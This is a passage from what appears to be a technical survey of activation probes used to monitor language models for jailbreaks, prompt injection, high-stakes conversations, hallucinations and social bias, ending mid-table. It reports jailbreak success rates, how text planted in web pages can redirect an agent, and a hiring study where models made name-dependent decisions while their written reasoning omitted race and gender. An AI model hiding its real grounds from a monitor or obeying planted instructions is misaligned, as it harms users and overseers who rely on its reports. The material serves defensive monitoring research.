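Alfano and colleagues then replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. The attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Of all Shade's attempts, 8.27% had succeeded, and the probe missed only 0.56% that had succeeded, so it flagged about 93% of the successful attacks. Most alarms came before the model began its answer.

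The protection is weaker against an attacker who can keep trying, because such an attacker needs only one success. Shade tried to elicit 88 kinds of harmful behaviour and succeeded at least once with 77 of them. For 16 of the 88, the probe missed at least one successful attack. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe resists attackers who adapt to it.

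A monitor meant to interrupt harm must also raise its alarm in time. Among the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe first raised an alarm before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795, and it never raised one in the other 168. It caught 94% of harmful sessions overall, but only 66% by the end of the first harmful chunk. An alarm after that chunk can still be useful, because the chunk is often only a request and the system can still stop the reply.

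How much the probe slows the system depends on which processor it runs on. With Beam on four graphics processors and 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of the same processors reduced output by 4.8% and increased the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than with four processors and no probe. An operator with a limited number of processors would do better to let the probe share one.

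### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI calls its probes "activation classifiers". According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company introduced them in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in a family of three. It trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each model.

In higher-risk uses, the classifiers monitor the model for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If they detect any, the system stops showing new text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue.

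Activation classifiers also recognise topics. OpenAI scans all conversations for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, using both activation classifiers and topic classifiers from earlier models. If any classifier flags a message, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policy determines whether to block the reply.

A monitor can escalate a case whenever any detector flags it, instead of averaging the detectors' scores. If two detectors each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, this rule misses only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful cases but wrongly flags nearly 2% of harmless ones. That trade-off is reasonable in a first stage, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

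OpenAI reports recall on a set of deliberately difficult cases:

| Domain | Overall | Prompts | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

These figures describe the complete monitoring system. The system card doesn't report how much the activation classifiers contribute, which layers they read, or how OpenAI trained them. It also doesn't report the complete system's false positive rate. A system that flagged every conversation would have 100% recall, so the table doesn't show how well the system separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

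OpenAI's statement that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models has the same gap. The increase could come from better detection, a lower threshold or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can obstruct legitimate users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

The system card discloses more about attacks. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found through automated search succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks during early testing and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could see the safety model's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. This result is hard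 to compare with Anthropic's, which looks much better, because the two tests covered different kinds of harm and gave attackers different access.

OpenAI's later publications say little about how well the classifiers work. *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, confirms that the company added them to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it mainly describes other improvements. The model itself refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol, and the monitoring takes in more context for high-risk users. *Safety overview* (2026) adds that whenever Astra is used with tools, another monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions to detect unauthorised actions.

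In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the first layer of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The layers above them are a model that reviews flagged behaviour, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human staff. Probes are therefore now used to catch misconduct by the model as well as dangerous requests by users.

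Alfano and colleagues summarise a design that OpenAI researchers published in November 2026. A small neural network processes each token's activation, and an attention probe combines the results, with a decay that presumably makes older tokens count less. Training uses one label per turn. The design is similar to those from Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, so at least three companies have developed small nonlinear probes that combine information across tokens.

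### Prompt injection

A detector of harmful topics is poorly suited to catching prompt injection, because the planted instructions may be harmless in themselves. For example, "Send this file to the accounts department" is an ordinary request from a user, but it may be an attack when it appears in a web page that the user only wanted summarised. A detector for prompt injection has to recognise that outside text has changed the task the model is carrying out.

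In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues looked for this change directly. They recorded the activation at the last token once before the model read the outside text and once after, and subtracted:

Δ = h_after − h_before

A linear probe then classified the difference. Subtraction removes much of the activation's information about the user's task, which varies widely between users and doesn't affect whether the outside text is hostile.

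Suppose that activations had two numbers, and that the second one rises when the model has an instruction to carry out an action.

| User's task | Outside text | h_before | h_after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a page | Harmless | (2.0, 0.5) | (2.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Summarise a page | Planted instruction | (2.0, 0.5) | (2.2, 1.9) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Send an email | Harmless | (1.0, 1.8) | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, 0.1) |

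The second number, taken after reading, is 1.9 both in the attack and in the harmless case where the user wanted an email sent. The difference is 1.4 in the attack and 0.1 in the harmless case, so a probe on the differences can easily tell them apart. A linear probe that received both activations side by side could learn to subtract them, but it would have twice as many weights to fit.

If the user's request comes first, one pass through the model produces both activations, because later text can't affect the activation at the request's last token.

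Abdelnabi and colleagues reported that their probe achieved an almost perfect AUROC on data unlike its training set. It also detected jailbreaks and malicious instructions in the outside text, although its training data contained neither. The probe had apparently learned to detect new instructions in general rather than particular attacks.

This breadth can also cause false alarms. If a programmer asks an agent to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, the model is supposed to carry out those instructions, but a probe that responds to any new instruction would flag them. The user's consent distinguishes this case from an attack, and it may be hard to recover from a difference that removes much of the user's request.

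One successor, *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), uses a detector that combines activations from middle layers with gradients, which measure how a loss would respond to small changes inside the model. It reports over 95% accuracy on unfamiliar data. But computing gradients requires a backward pass through the model, so the detector loses one of the main advantages of a probe, which is that it adds little computation.

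Results on agents are less encouraging. In Gao's small tests on AgentDojo, a probe with a high AUROC caught none of the successful attacks when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

The need for a detector also depends on how often the model falls for an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in tests with an automated attacker. These figures measure the model's own behaviour, without a separate detector.

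Suppose an agent reads a million documents, 100 of which contain an attack, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector would flag about 10,000 harmless documents, however well the agent resists attacks.

| Model's resistance | Attacks that succeed without a detector | Successes the detector prevents | Harmless documents flagged per success prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
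| 96.23% | 3.8 | 3.4 | about 2,900 |
| 99.79% | 0.21 | 0.19 | about 53,000 |

Stopping the agent at every alarm becomes harder to justify as the model becomes more resistant to prompt injection. The calculation assumes that the detector is equally good at catching successful and failed attacks, and real attackers may succeed more often than those in OpenAI's tests. It may be better to use such a detector to require confirmation before the agent takes an irreversible action, such as making a payment, after reading a flagged document. The detector could also help an operator find sources that repeatedly contain planted instructions.

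### High-stakes conversations

Some monitors flag conversations that deserve closer attention, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes interactions, in which a mistake or misuse could do significant harm. A nurse's legitimate question about a drug dose would count.

Researchers trained probes on artificial conversations and tested them on other datasets, including real conversations. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, using roughly a millionth of the computation. This suggests that probes trained on artificial data can work on real text.

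A high-stakes alarm can justify sending the conversation to a monitor that uses more compute or to a more careful model, but it can't justify a refusal, because many of the flagged conversations are those in which people most need an answer. A fairly high false positive rate is acceptable when flagged conversations are only rerouted, but the threshold still matters, since Gao's monitor for the same task had a high AUROC and still missed more than a third of high-stakes requests.

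### Rules built from smaller detectors

The probes so far each produce a single score, and changing what they detect usually means collecting new labels and training again. *GAVEL* (January 2026) proposes training detectors for smaller components, which it calls cognitive elements, and combining them with written rules. Examples of elements are making a threat and processing a payment. A rule for extortion might be:

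flag if (threat) and (demand for payment)

An operator could add a condition for conversations framed as fiction, or write different rules for a bank and a game. As long as the elements exist, neither change requires further training. A reviewer can also see which elements set off an alarm, which a single score for "harmful" doesn't show.

Requiring several elements at once reduces false alarms at the expense of recall. If each detector has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, the results are:

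| Elements required | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.0125% |

In practice, the false positive rate would fall more slowly. A crime novel may contain both a threat and a demand for payment, so the rule can wrongly flag it even when both detectors are correct. Preventing such errors requires a better rule rather than more accurate detectors.

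An operator can inspect the named elements much like the units of a concept layer. But GAVEL detects them in the activations of an ordinary model, whose output doesn't have to pass through them. A dangerous request that involves none of the listed elements would therefore trigger no alarm, and the operator would have to discover the omission some other way before writing a rule for it.

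## Detecting hallucination

Harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in their content, but an answer with the wrong birth year reads just like one with the right year. Whoever labels the answer must therefore check a source outside it. The choice of source determines what a probe trained on the labels can detect.

### Three targets and their labels

A hallucination detector can look for false claims, claims that the source doesn't support, or invented names. Each target needs its own labels, because a detector can be right by one standard and wrong by another. For example, a leaflet might say that a clinic opened in 1987, when it really opened in 1978. A summary that repeats the leaflet's date is false even though the leaflet supports it, and correcting the date would make the summary true but no longer supported. If the summary also names a founder, Dr Helena Marsh, who never existed,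 the error is in that one name.

| Target | Usual source of labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the world | A stored correct answer to a short question | Long answers contain many statements, and no stored answer covers them all |
| Statement unsupported by a document | A person or a second language model compares the reply with the document | A true statement from elsewhere counts as an error |
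| Invented name, date or citation | A language model looks up each one on the web | An obscure but real name can look invented |

Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, labelled 15,000 answers about short passages without human annotators. Their automatic rule counts an answer as supported if it contains the reference answer or is close to it in meaning, so it would accept "It was not Paris" when the reference is "Paris". When the passage doesn't answer the question, only a reply such as "not stated" counts as correct. They also had a second language model compare each answer with the passage, and used its verdicts as the main training labels.

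A rule that looks for the correct answer also marks "I don't know" and other admissions of uncertainty as wrong, even though they mislead nobody. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that only a confident error should count as a hallucination. By their count, only 35% of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error.

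### Semantic entropy and the early probes

Much of this research goes back to a 2023 paper by Azaria and Mitchell, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They trained classifiers on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false. According to *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026), the method reads the activation at the last token. The experiment doesn't support the word "lying", because separating true statements from false ones doesn't show whether the model intends to deceive.

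Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in the same year, needs no access to activations. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. A second program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the entropy of the groups is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Suppose someone asks a model ten times where each of three poets was born, and no two answers have the same wording.

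| Poet | What the ten answers mean | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 Vienna, 1 Graz | 0.47 bits |
| B | 4 Vienna, 3 Graz, 2 Linz, 1 Salzburg | 1.85 bits |
| C | 10 Vienna, although the poet was born in Prague | 0 bits |

Counting different wordings instead of different meanings would give log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for all three poets. Semantic entropy correctly marks the answers about B as less reliable than those about A. But it gives the wrong answer about C the best possible score, because the model always makes the same mistake.

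Sampling also takes a lot of computation, which *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) estimates at five to ten times that of a single answer. To reduce this computation, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy from activations at the last token of the prompt or the second-last token of the answer. Such a probe needs no fact-checked labels, since the sampled entropy serves as the label. It is somewhat less accurate than sampling, and because it is trained to predict uncertainty, it would not be expected to flag the answer about poet C.

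### Invented names and dates in long answers

Most early tests used questions with one short answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for answers of several paragraphs that mix correct and invented details. They looked for invented entities such as people, dates and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries in the text and a monitor can score it as soon as the model writes it.

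Obeso and colleagues asked models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases, and for references to publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in the answers, searched the web for each and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

Only some of an entity's tokens may be wrong, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002". The training loss therefore combines a term for every token with a term for the highest score within each entity, and the weight shifts gradually from the first term to the second during training. The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and each entity's final score is the highest score among its tokens.

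The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, except in the last column. The adapters are small trainable additions to the layers below the detector. They change the model's activations, so a detector that uses them is not strictly a probe.

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Detector with adapters | Linear probe's recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 65% |
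| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 65% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 86% |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 69% |

HealthBench and MATH were not in the training data. The probe's good result on MATH is surprising, because a solution can be wrong without containing an invented entity. Results on four other models, from 7 to 24 billion parameters, were similar. Semantic entropy does worst on long answers, but it was designed for short ones, so Obeso and colleagues had to adapt it.

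These detectors still make many mistakes. If an answer contains 50 entities, ten of them invented, the linear probe at this setting would catch six or seven of the invented ones and wrongly flag four of the 40 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues also had Llama abandon an answer whenever a score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for production. The method can also miss a false statement that links two real entities, such as a real scientist and a prize that someone else won.

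The labels contain errors too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Suppose it made random errors at those rates on real answers, half of whose entities were invented. Then 84% of the entities it called hallucinated would really be invented, and so would 19% of those it called supported. Against these labels, a detector that was always right would have an AUROC of only

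(1 + 0.84 − 0.19) / 2 ≈ 0.82

and a different share of invented entities would not raise this above 0.83. The detector with adapters scores 0.90. Either the labelling works better on real answers than in the test, or the detector has learned some of its systematic mistakes, such as treating obscure names as invented.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) used the same kind of labels to compare a linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen 2.5 7B. The network raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.902 to 0.953, but recall at a 10% false positive rate rose only from 69% to 70%. That gain in recall is too small to justify much extra complexity. The paper's table also lists the same figures for accuracy as for AUROC, so one of those columns is probably a mistake.

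### The mean-shift study

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) examines what a probe detects when it separates true answers from false ones. The study used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets containing both kinds of answer. The models processed these answers instead of generating their own, and the probe was applied to the activation at each answer's last token.

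One can picture the activations of true answers as a cloud of points, and those of false answers as a second cloud with nearly the same shape, slightly to one side. The mean shift is the line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other:

δ = μ_false − μ_true

where each μ is an average activation. Lee and colleagues trained classifiers with and without this direction and averaged the results over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

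| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole activation, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| The whole activation, without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Only the position along the mean shift | 0.834 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The other directions are useless alone but raise the score from 0.834 to 0.952 when the classifier also has the mean shift. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the subject of the question moves both up or down together, with a standard deviation of 1. The first number is also higher by 1 for false answers and has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

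| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First number | 0.75 |
| Second number | 0.50 |
| First number minus second | 0.99 |

The second number contains no information about truth, but subtracting it removes the variation due to the subject. A probe on a real activation can use thousands of other numbers in this way.

The linear probe's fall to chance once the mean shift is removed is only weak evidence that the signal is simple. Without that shift, any weighted sum of an activation's components has the same average for true and false answers, so a linear probe can barely separate them, whatever else the activations contain. A small neural network trained on the whole activation provides better evidence, because it came within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine cases.

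These results come from paired examples, in which the dataset supplies a true and a false answer. In ordinary use, the model writes the answer itself. It may assign low probability to an error that someone else wrote, but its own errors are continuations to which it assigned high probability. The paired answers may also differ in style, because in some datasets a language model wrote the false ones. Lee and colleagues ruled out length as the main explanation, since length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, but they acknowledge that they can't exclude other such differences.

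They also ran a small test on 817 of Qwen 2.5 7B's own answers. The mean shift from the paired examples scored 0.477, no better than guessing, and was almost at right angles to the mean shift for the model's own answers. Results from Obeso and colleagues show that a probe trained on a model's own answers can still work, but 0.952 is not an estimate of how well such a probe would do.

The same reservation applies to Aiersilan's study of quantized models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per weight, read paired answers from four datasets, and linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. Each test set had only about 80 examples, and the figures are for the layer that did best on them, which inflates the scores. The study did not compare these models with full-precision versions, so it is also unclear how much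 the compression reduced accuracy, if at all.

Methods that sample several answers scored at most 0.541 in this study. They measure how much a model's answers to a question vary, which is the same whether the dataset supplies the true answer or the false one, so they could not distinguish the two. As Aiersilan points out, the low scores reflect the design of the test rather than the methods.

### Prediction before the answer begins

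If a probe can predict from the question that the model will probably get the answer wrong, the system can look up documents first or pass the question to a stronger model. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to make these errors easier to predict by adding a few trained embeddings, typically about five, to the input. These are lists of numbers in the same format as token embeddings, but they don't correspond to any word. Training adjusts them together with a linear probe and leaves the model unchanged.

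They tested Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on general knowledge, school mathematics and medical exam questions. For probes that read the activations after the answer, the added embeddings raised the AUROC on the 32-billion-parameter model from 0.755 to 0.868 for general knowledge, from 0.704 to 0.783 for mathematics and from 0.737 to 0.838 for medicine. On the smallest model, the probes remained near chance for medicine. In eight of nine cases, a probe that had the added embeddings but read only the question did better than an ordinary linear probe that also read the answer.

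The added embeddings usually worked best at the start of the input. In that position they change the activations of every later token, so the model has to process the question again for the monitor.

A probe on the question also cannot predict whether a particular answer will be correct when that depends on chance. If the model picks its words at random and would answer a certain question correctly half the time, the activations before the answer are the same whether it turns out right or wrong. The best the probe can do is estimate a 50% risk of error, and only a monitor that uses the answer itself can distinguish the two outcomes.

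### Grounding Probes

A company that uses a model through an API cannot run probes on it, because the company never receives the model's activations. Rathmayr and colleagues instead have a separate open model, the observer, read the document, the question and the finished answer. A linear probe averages the observer's activations over the answer's tokens, at a layer near the middle, and estimates whether the answer contains anything the document does not support.

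The probe was trained on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked unsupported passages in the output of six models. On another 2,700 answers, its AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894, depending on the observer. The best text classifier tested, which was trained on the same collection to mark unsupported passages, had an AUROC of 0.864. Averaging the classifier's and the best probe's scores for each answer raised the AUROC to 0.924, which suggests the two make partly different mistakes.

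Asking the observers directly whether the document supported the answer gave only 0.418 to 0.728. The probe had learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the observers had a single untested prompt, so this gap doesn't measure how much more information the activations contain than the verdict does.

The combined AUROC of 0.894 for the best probe also slightly overstates its performance. The six models differ greatly in how often they write unsupported content, from 9.3% of answers for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, so a detector scores higher just by recognising the style of the weaker models. When the AUROC is calculated separately for each model, the average is 0.857. Leaving one model out of the training data changed the results by at most about 0.02, so the probe probably works on models it has not seen. But all six models date from 2023, and current models may make subtler errors.

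An operator has to set the threshold for the model being checked. At the default threshold, the probe's F1 score was 0.76 overall but only 0.40 for the two models with unsupported content in about a tenth of their answers. Error rates vary even more at the token level. In the three datasets that *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) uses for a similar token-level method, people or programs had marked between 6% and 59% of the tokens as hallucinated.

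The observer also needs an extra pass over the whole text, which took 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer. It must run at the same numerical precision as in training. When the precision differed by accident, Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, so an operator who quantizes a model should retrain its probes.

### Uncertainty and falsehood

A probe on a model's activations cannot, in general, separate true answers from false ones when the model is equally sure of both. Researchers often say that a model "knows" when it is wrong, which would require its activations to differ between these cases. Suppose a model learned the name of a country's president before an election that the president then lost. If it is asked who the president is on the day before the handover and again on the day after, it computes exactly the same activations and gives the same answer, which is true the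 first time and false the second. Any probe on those activations therefore gives both answers the same score.

A probe can therefore detect only properties that often accompany falsehood, such as a lack of stored information about the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) separates errors that come from missing information from errors that rest on something the model has learned. A model with no information about a little-known person called Brenda Johnston may invent a plausible birthplace such as Portland. But if it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using a real association between the two, the same one that lets it say correctly that he studied there.

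To classify the errors, they put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the last token to the person or thing in the question and measured how much the probabilities for the answer changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as an association error. They then trained probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

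| What the detector uses | Errors from missing knowledge | Errors from learned associations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Part of this contrast comes from the way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as missing knowledge when the answer depended less on the subject than correct answers do, so a probe that measures this dependence will easily detect such errors. But this doesn't explain the low scores in the right-hand column. Those probes had 1,000 examples each of correct answers and association errors, and still distinguished them poorly.

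A good overall score can hide this weakness. Association errors made up 16% of Llama's mistakes. For a detector that scored 0.93 on one kind of error and 0.69 on the other, the AUROC over all errors would be

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

Association errors made up about 1% of mistakes on the least-known subjects but about 29% on the best-known, which people probably ask about more often.

Kim and colleagues sorted errors by asking each question in up to 30 wordings, without examining the model's internals. If at least one wording produced the correct answer, they treated the knowledge as available. If none did and no answer expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation.

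When the model was told only to answer, 36% of its wrong responses were confabulations. When it was also given the option of saying that it didn't know, this share fell to 4%, and admissions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So for most of the persistent errors, the model would admit uncertainty if given the option. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, although the rate varied widely between detectors. Their average scores were highest on questions where the model admitted uncertainty, so a benchmark that counts these admissions as hallucinations makes the detectors look better than they are.

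Among these detectors, those that read internal signals were best at finding confabulations. This is consistent with Cheang and colleagues' findings, because an error that persists through every rewording can come either from missing knowledge, which probes detect well, or from a firmly learned mistake, which they mostly miss.

Detectors also work on text from other models, which is further evidence against the idea that they rely on a model's private knowledge of its own errors. When Obeso and colleagues applied a detector built on one model to text from another, its AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the first model's text. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest model usually made the best detector, whichever model had written the answer. Larger models encode more knowledge for judging claims, so much of the signal probably reflects how plausible the text is to the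 model processing it.

### Transfer to other subjects and datasets

Hallucination probes often do much worse on data unlike their training set. The table gives AUROCs on datasets that played little or no part in training.

| Study | Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Two of general knowledge, mathematics and medicine | The third | 0.51–0.63 |
| Lee and colleagues | One paired dataset, plus 500 examples of another | The other | 0.64–0.75 |
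| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth | Question answering from HaluEval | 0.84–0.94 |
| | | Dialogue from HaluEval | 0.68–0.80 |
| | | Summaries from HaluEval | 0.64–0.70 |
| Obeso and colleagues, linear probe on Llama 70B | Long factual answers and trivia | Long medical answers | 0.87 |
| | | Mathematics | 0.86 |

In the study by Lee and colleagues, probes trained fully on the test dataset reached about 0.93, so the 500 examples recovered only part of the loss. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) looks for the step at which a chain of reasoning goes wrong. The better of its two detectors scored between 0.59 and 0.91, depending on which dataset was left out of its training. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports a smaller loss. On a measure based on precision and recall, its probes trained on trivia questions scored 5 to 16 points lower on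 two other question collections than probes trained on those collections.

Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination lie along different directions. The mean shifts of their three datasets were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they split one dataset by question category, the mean shifts of the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. They take this as a sign that the type of hallucination matters more than quirks of the datasets. But the two halves also share a format and a method of writing false answers, so quirks of the dataset would produce the same pattern.

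The length of the training answers also affects how well a probe transfers. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of specialised probes on short answers, while probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones. Short questions take far less work to label, which is a reason to train on them alone despite the weaker transfer. The good transfer to medical answers may be partly due to using the same procedure to label the training and test data.

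A larger training set doesn't make up for examples that differ in kind from the answers a probe will monitor. For three of their observers, Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on 428,619 question-answering examples without documents, and these scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on RAGTruth. Probes trained on 15,090 examples with documents and human labels scored 0.88 to 0.89. The two sets of probes differed in other ways too, but after the researchers removed the largest of those differences, the probes trained on the smaller set still scored at least 0.08 higher. A builder with a limited budget should therefore spend it on labelling answers from the service that the probe will monitor.

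## Detecting social bias

Most social bias, other than slurs and openly stereotyped replies, shows up only when someone compares many outputs. A single rejected job application rarely shows that a model is biased, because the model might have rejected the same application under any other name. By contrast, someone can identify a wrong birth year from a single answer by checking a reference book. A detector for harmful content can look for slurs and openly stereotyped replies.

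The comparison also has to be fairly large. Suppose an auditor submits 111 résumés twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, and the model's decision differs in ten cases, eight of them in the woman's favour. The interview rate is then 6/111, or 5.4 points, higher for women. If the ten differences were only random variation, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur with a probability of

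2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 11%

With 1,110 résumés and a split of 80 to 20, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Because this evidence comes from many résumés taken together, a monitor that scores one reply at a time can't raise a useful alarm for this kind of bias. Activations are more useful in an audit, where they can help show whether a trait such as gender or race causes the gap.

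### Presence and use

A probe that recovers an applicant's gender from a model's activations shows that the activations contain this information. That is to be expected when the applicant's name is in the text, and it doesn't show that gender affects the model's decision.

Take two applications that are identical except for the names, Anna Weber and Thomas Weber, and suppose that activations had two numbers. Two models compute the same activations but turn them into decisions differently. Each invites an applicant whose score is above zero:

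score A = 0.8 h₁ − 0.6 h₂ − 0.5

score B = h₁ − 1.8

To test whether a model uses gender, an auditor first averages the activations for many texts about women and many about men. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction *u*. The auditor then moves every activation along *u* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups and leaves the rest of it unchanged:

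h′ = h − (u · h − b) u

Here the two applicants' activations can also serve as the group averages, which gives u = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 2.

| | Anna | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2.6, 1.8) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Position along *u* | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Score A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Activation after removal | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 1.0) |
| Score A after removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score B after removal | 0.2 | 0.2 |

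A gender probe works equally well on both models, but only model B uses gender to judge the applicants. It rejects Thomas before the removal and treats the applicants alike afterward, whereas model A treats them alike both times.

A simpler version of the test sets the position along *u* to zero. In the example, this would turn both activations into (0.8, −0.6), far from anything the model normally computes, and model B would reject both applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that setting the position to zero left some models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint. They also applied the formula at every token and layer, since attention could otherwise bring the information back from the name.

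An auditor should look at the gap between paired applications, not just the number of changed decisions, because even random edits can change many answers, as in the triage study.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked Mistral-7B to predict how groups of Americans, such as young Democrats, would answer survey questions, and found that the model represented differences between the groups but made little use of them. In some attention heads, the distances between groups matched real differences of opinion fairly well, with correlations of up to about 0.6. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predicted answers by only about 0.004, compared with an average error of 0.37. This insensitivity to identity is a failure when simulating a survey, but an auditor would welcome it in a hiring model. When Robbani replaced activations directly, the effect on answers was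 clearest for groups defined by race and political ideology, which the model's activations represented relatively poorly. How well a probe reads a trait is therefore a poor guide to how much the trait affects the model's answers, at least in the one model that Robbani tested this way.

### The hiring study

Karvonen and Marks tested whether language models treat applicants for information technology jobs equally. They used real résumés and changed only the name, pronouns and email address to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

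With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for a short explanation before the decision removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

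Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a former military technician called Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. It described Williams's skills as transferable but said Baker lacked experience at modern technology companies. Its decision depended on the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

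For four open models, Karvonen and Marks then removed the race and gender directions. They had computed these directions from short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, so the test on real résumés also showed whether the directions carry over to new text. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

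| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
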